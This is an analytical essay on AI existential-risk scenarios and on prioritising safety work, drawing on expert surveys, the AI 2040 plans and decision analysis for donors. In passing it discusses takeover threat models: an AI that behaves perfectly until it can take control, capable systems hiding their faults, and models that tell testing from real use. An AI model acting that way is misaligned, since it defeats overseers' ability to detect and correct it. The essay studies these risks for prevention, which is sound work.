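*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how it had probably happened. The survey went to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. It named five scenarios: sudden takeover by a single superintelligence, the "whimper", the "bang", a war that AI made possible, and deliberate misuse. Respondents gave each a median probability of 10 to 12.5 percent and gave "other scenarios" 20 percent, although few of those had any public write-up.

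Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios 10 percent or less. The median respondent put 50 percent on the three misalignment scenarios together. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that people tended slightly to worry most about risks in their own field, with those in policy leaning towards war and misuse and those in technical work towards alignment failures.

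A likely cause of catastrophe doesn't always point to one kind of work. Carlier and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They meant this to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI, built in time, would have prevented, although one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Preventing that war might require faster AI development, while preventing a war over AI might require slower development.

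*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent study with 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

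Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also gave estimates for a world where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if practices don't change | With pragmatic mitigations |
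|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10 percent with mitigations: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics did not stay above 10 percent, which suggests that the experts think affordable measures would do more to reduce racing than to reduce concentrated power.

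Saeri and colleagues offer two other explanations: mitigations may already be under way, and a higher starting figure can fall further. The second can't be the whole explanation, because concentration of power started higher than competitive dynamics and fell less. But different groups of experts rated different risks, and the 16.6 percent figure has a confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6, so small differences mean little.

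A bigger problem with taking comfort from the 7 percent is that the estimate depends on companies and governments making the effort, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people. So even if racing is easy to fix once people cooperate, the estimate is compatible with it being very hard to fix before then.

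The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. A cyberattack costing $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if the world recovered within a year, so these figures are a poor guide to permanent harm. The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone make a pathogen, experts could reasonably count the deaths under any of three risks in the table, so adding up the rows would count the same deaths several times. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which mitigations would work.

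### Matching the work to the assumptions

The table matches eight kinds of work to the assumptions that make them most useful.

| Assumption | Pathway it supports | Work it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps before anyone can react | Sudden takeover | Alignment research before deployment, including deployment inside the company |
| Faults show up early and people can still repair them | Takeover after wide deployment | Detecting incidents, reporting them and responding |
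| The damage depends on what people connect AI to | Takeover after wide deployment; accidental war | Limits on permissions, such as human approval of each counterattack |
| Attackers can steal or copy a dangerous model | Mass misuse | Security at AI companies, and defences that don't depend on controlling the model |
| Rivals race because they can't see what the others are doing | Both kinds of takeover; preventive war | Transparency about capabilities and internal use |
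| Rivals would slow down together but not alone | Both kinds of takeover | Agreements on pace, with ways to check compliance |
| A few people control AI that obeys them | Seizure of power | Checks on concentrated power, such as outside searches for hidden loyalties |
| The economy and the state stop needing people | Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that keep people influential without relying on the value of their labour |

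Some of this work is nearly useless if its assumption is false. Incident reporting would do little about an AI that behaves perfectly until it can take control, because there would be no earlier incidents to report. Alignment research, even if it succeeded completely, would give a would-be dictator AI forces that follow orders more reliably.

Researchers still lack a working method for addressing some pathways, while for others the methods exist but developers don't use them. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, contains examples of both. It finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. More research would do little to prevent incidents like these, but a law,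 an insurer or a large customer that required existing precautions could do much more.

For loss of control, Singapore AISI's priorities include tests that still work when a model can distinguish testing from real use, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI. Researchers don't have reliable versions of either, so a strict law would force companies to run tests that might not detect the problem.

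Developers of open-weight models can't control the copies that people download, so safety work has to happen before release or outside the model. According to Singapore AISI, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Outside the model, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which helps no matter which model the customer used.

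The 2026 edition of the Singapore consensus made societal resilience a separate category of research because misuse and malfunctions had increased so much since the 2025 edition. Resilience work includes patching software faster, sharing incident reports and preparing for attacks that get through. It is also the natural response to Kasirzadeh's account of collapse after many small failures. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence that adapts to people's defences.

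### Single systems or many actors?

People who agree about how a catastrophe would happen can still disagree about how to prevent it. In the debate over the Production Web, Critch and Christiano largely agreed that the scenario requires both badly aligned AI and firms that can't coordinate, but each wanted researchers to work on a different one of these two problems.

Critch wants more research on how large numbers of AI systems, serving many people and companies, will affect one another. Companies already have a commercial reason to make their products do what customers want, so somebody will probably fund research on aligning single systems. They have little reason to study how their products will interact with many others. Better alignment of single systems could also make firms willing to hand over more work to AI sooner.

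Christiano prioritizes alignment because honest AI advisers would also help rival firms coordinate, by warning their boards and drafting an agreement. Without such advisers, people would have to negotiate using AI systems that might be misleading them.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah reviewed Critch's story and Christiano's patching scenario, and thought that fixing either failure would make the stories much less plausible. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but that this difference mattered less than which problem a researcher found more interesting.

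Arithmetic supports part of Shah's view. Suppose a catastrophe of this kind requires both misalignment and a failure of coordination. If misalignment has a 50 percent chance, and coordination then has a 40 percent chance of failing, the catastrophe has a 20 percent chance. Cutting either failure's probability by a tenth lowers that to 18 percent, so the better project is the one that achieves a given proportional cut with fewer resources.

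The choice between the two kinds of work depends on the pathways that need only one of the failures. A single developer with no rivals could still lose control of a superintelligence, and only alignment work would help. If states went to war with drones that obeyed perfectly, only work on relations between states would help. Someone who shared the median view in the 2020 survey, which put half the probability on misalignment, would have a reason to fund both.

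Critch's point about commercial incentives is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant booking the wrong flight. Customers can't return a system for disloyalty that it hides, so companies may underfund the part of single-system alignment that matters most in the takeover pathways, even while they spend heavily on making their products obedient.

### How political will changes the work

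The best kind of safety work also depends on how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. In 2025 the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out four plans, labelled A to D, for decreasing amounts of political will. Greenblatt later co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a long scenario built around the most ambitious of the four. *AI 2040* also sketches an indefinite halt called Plan S. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises each plan in a line. The last column of the table is an inference from the conditions each plan assumes.

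| Plan | What people are willing to do | Work that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| S | Halt the development of more advanced AI indefinitely | Enforcing the halt and preparing for a much later restart |
| A | The United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify | Verification, long research programmes on alignment, and keeping power spread out |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI projects to gain time | Avoiding escalation, and checks on the American project |
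| C | A careful leader spends some of its lead on safety | Research and tests that are ready before the leader pauses |
| D | Developers race at full speed | Fixes cheap enough for a racing company to adopt, and evidence that could change people's minds |

Under Plan C, a shortage of time restricts which safety work is useful. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a responsible company leads its competitors by between 1 and 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months. A three-year research programme would help only if somebody had started it long before. The roadmap describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows its advice. It also describes real companies as likely to behave much less sensibly.

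The company could use some of its AI systems to gain more time, for instance by having them design equipment for verifying an international agreement or produce demonstrations that convince a government of the danger. If this worked, the company would move from Plan C towards Plan A, where slower research becomes worthwhile again.

The roadmap also considers a leading company that stops advancing its AI, lets competitors overtake it, and gives them its safety research. This would send governments a credible signal because the company would be giving up its lead. But the new leader might not use the research, and chief executives push hard to stay ahead, so the roadmap considers this choice unlikely.

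### A plan for ten more years

*AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo from late July, list four principles:

- Buy time by preventing a runaway acceleration of AI research.
- Make AI research completely transparent, while keeping customers' conversations private.
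- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the progress reversible in case the agreement collapses.

The last principle addresses a problem that the other three create. Data centres keep growing during a slowdown, so a race that resumed after five years could go much faster than the original. Kokotajlo therefore proposes that countries agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. It would be strange for a government to honour this clause just when it had stopped trusting its rival, so the plan depends on somebody being able to enforce it.

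Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Kokotajlo considers this feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The equipment for these checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new centre. Secret projects could still exist, but Kokotajlo expects them to fall behind projects that share their research.

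The plan allows a decade because some faults may be hard to find and fixing them could involve repeated delays. OpenAI could look for the fault after the Hugging Face incident and make a repeat less likely, but Kokotajlo worries about faults that developers can't find this way because a capable system is hiding them. Developers would probably also have to stop several times, change their methods and repeat some training. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish even in ten years, so the plan relies on first producing trustworthy AI researchers at about human level, which could then do much of the work. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

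Its authors don't think the plan is likely to be adopted. Timewell reports their estimates as 3 to 15 percent for Plan A and 25 to 50 percent for Plan D, the most likely path. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)", a broader description that may explain the higher range. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the plan is adopted. Combined with the interview's 5 to 20 percent, that gives a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

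A plan can deserve a lot of work even if it is unlikely to happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so suppose the risk is 55 percent in a full-speed race and 15 percent under Plan A. If campaigners made Plan A 10 percentage points more likely and the race 10 points less likely, the overall risk would fall by 4 points. If the race has a 40 percent chance of happening, technical researchers could achieve the same reduction by cutting the risk within it from 55 to 45 percent. Neither kind of work is obviously better, and someone less pessimistic about the race would see less benefit in both.

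Commenters on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that if someone found a far more efficient way to train AI, superintelligence might run on modest hardware, and inspecting giant data centres would no longer be enough. One commenter proposed restricting the publication of new methods instead, much as the United States restricts information about nuclear weapons. This would reverse the plan's principle of transparency. An author replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter measures given enough political will and a way to limit the drawbacks.

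So the disagreement depends on whether progress in algorithms requires large amounts of computing power. Another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of it does. If so, controlling chips would also slow progress in algorithms. Someone who expects a breakthrough from a small group with few chips should put more work into restricting knowledge, or into Plan S.

*AI 2040* also addresses some pathways much better than others. In its scenario, competition between many similar AI products keeps any one company from ruling the country. But by 2036 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone else can live comfortably on a citizens' dividend. A population that lives on payments from the state and can no longer strike is close to the starting point of gradual disempowerment. A successful Plan A would therefore increase the need for institutions that keep people influential, and would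 leave perhaps a decade to build them.

Kokotajlo also recommends smaller steps that don't need a treaty, including keeping track of chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring AI experts into government. One proposal would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and no more than 20 percent for research and development. In Gan's model of a race, laboratories use half their computing power for capability research alone. Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too. If they didn't, the United States would lose some of its lead by acting first.

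### Choosing before anyone knows

People have to fund safety work before they know how fast AI will develop. Suppose a donor can pay for either alignment research or incident response. To use invented numbers, if takeoff is fast, alignment research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and incident response cuts it by 2. If takeoff is slow, alignment research cuts it by 1 point and incident response by 6. The better choice then depends on how likely a fast takeoff is.

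If p is the probability of a fast world, the research cuts the risk by 10p + (1 − p) on average, and incident response cuts it by 2p + 6(1 − p). The two are equal when 1 + 9p = 6 − 4p, which gives p = 5/13, or about 38 percent, and the research is the better choice above that. The donor can therefore prefer the research even if they think a slow world is somewhat more likely, because the research cuts the risk so much in a fast one.

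The donor could also split the money equally between two options. The first part of a budget often does the most good, so the table assumes that half the money achieves 70 percent of the benefit of the full amount, and that the benefits of the two halves can be added together. It shows the average cut in risk, in percentage points.

| Choice | 10% chance of a fast world | 38% chance | 80% chance |
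|---|---|---|---|
| All on alignment research | 1.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| All on incident response | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Half on each | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |

Splitting the money between the two projects is best whenever the chance of a fast world is between about 15 and 71 percent. Two people who put that chance at 25 and 65 percent could therefore disagree about timelines and still agree on how to spend the money. Without diminishing returns, splitting would never beat funding only the better project.

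A donor would also benefit from learning whether the world is fast before choosing a project. At a 38 percent chance of a fast world, always picking the right project would cut the risk by an average of 7.5 points instead of 4.5. This is a reason to fund work like METR's measurements of how fast AI research is accelerating, provided the results arrive before the donor has spent the money.

Timing favours preparing for the fast world first, because in a slow world the donor could see that progress was slow and fund the other project later. Suppose that, in a slow world, funding incident response late still cuts the risk by 4 points instead of 6, and funding research late still cuts it by the full 1 point, while a fast world leaves no time for a second project. Starting with research then cuts the risk by 10 points in a fast world and 5 in a slow one, compared with 2 and 7 for starting with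 incident response. Research is therefore the better project to start with if the probability of a fast world is above 20 percent, down from 38 percent when the donor can't fund the other project later.

This argument is weaker for work that takes decades. A country can't quickly create courts, unions or tax systems that protect people whose labour nobody needs, and people may lose the influence they would need to create them. The opportunity to prevent gradual disempowerment might therefore close early, even though the process is slow.

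### Options that help in every scenario

A donor who doesn't trust any of these probabilities might look for work that does fairly well whatever happens. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took this approach to public policy. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, which differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators considered more than forty policies and kept twenty that did well across all five futures. They gave extra weight to policies they recommended confidently and ranked among their top ten.

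The six most urgent measures include research on AI safety, AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Governments would need such experts to inspect a secretive laboratory, to negotiate a slowdown, or to cope with cheap and widely available AI, so the case for hiring them doesn't depend on any one forecast.

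But CFG asks what would strengthen Europe's position, and a policy can do that in every scenario without making a catastrophe less likely. Its list of urgent measures also includes more European computing power and a unified capital market to finance AI companies. These might protect Europe from depending on a foreign monopoly, but they might also add competitors to a race, which makes disaster more likely in several of the models.

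A project that does fairly well in every world isn't always the best choice, even for a donor who cares only about catastrophe. Suppose a third project would cut the risk by 4 points in both the fast and the slow world. Its worst result is much better than that of either specialised project. But whatever the odds of each world, at least one of the specialised projects cuts the risk by about 4.5 points or more on average, so the third project is never the best choice for a donor with a definite view of the odds. It is attractive only to a donor who can't estimate the odds or particularly wants to avoid wasting the money.

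CFG says its twenty policies work as a system and warns governments not to pick only the ones they like. A joint European AI laboratory, for example, would need the extra computing power that another policy provides. Even if each policy suits many futures, the package still depends on governments carrying out most of it.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a similar complaint about Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it says can succeed only if eight conditions all hold. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, the plan would have a 43 percent chance of working. The post argues for plans with few conditions and several ways to succeed, and reports that, for this reason, the broadest plan published so far favours building the means to halt AI development worldwide.

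Adding a second, independent plan with the same odds would raise the chance of at least one working to 68 percent. The gain depends on the plans having no shared weak point. If both needed rivals to accept inspections, and there was only a 50 percent chance of that, the chance of at least one working would fall to 36 percent. Some safety work should therefore be work that one company or country can do without its rivals' consent.
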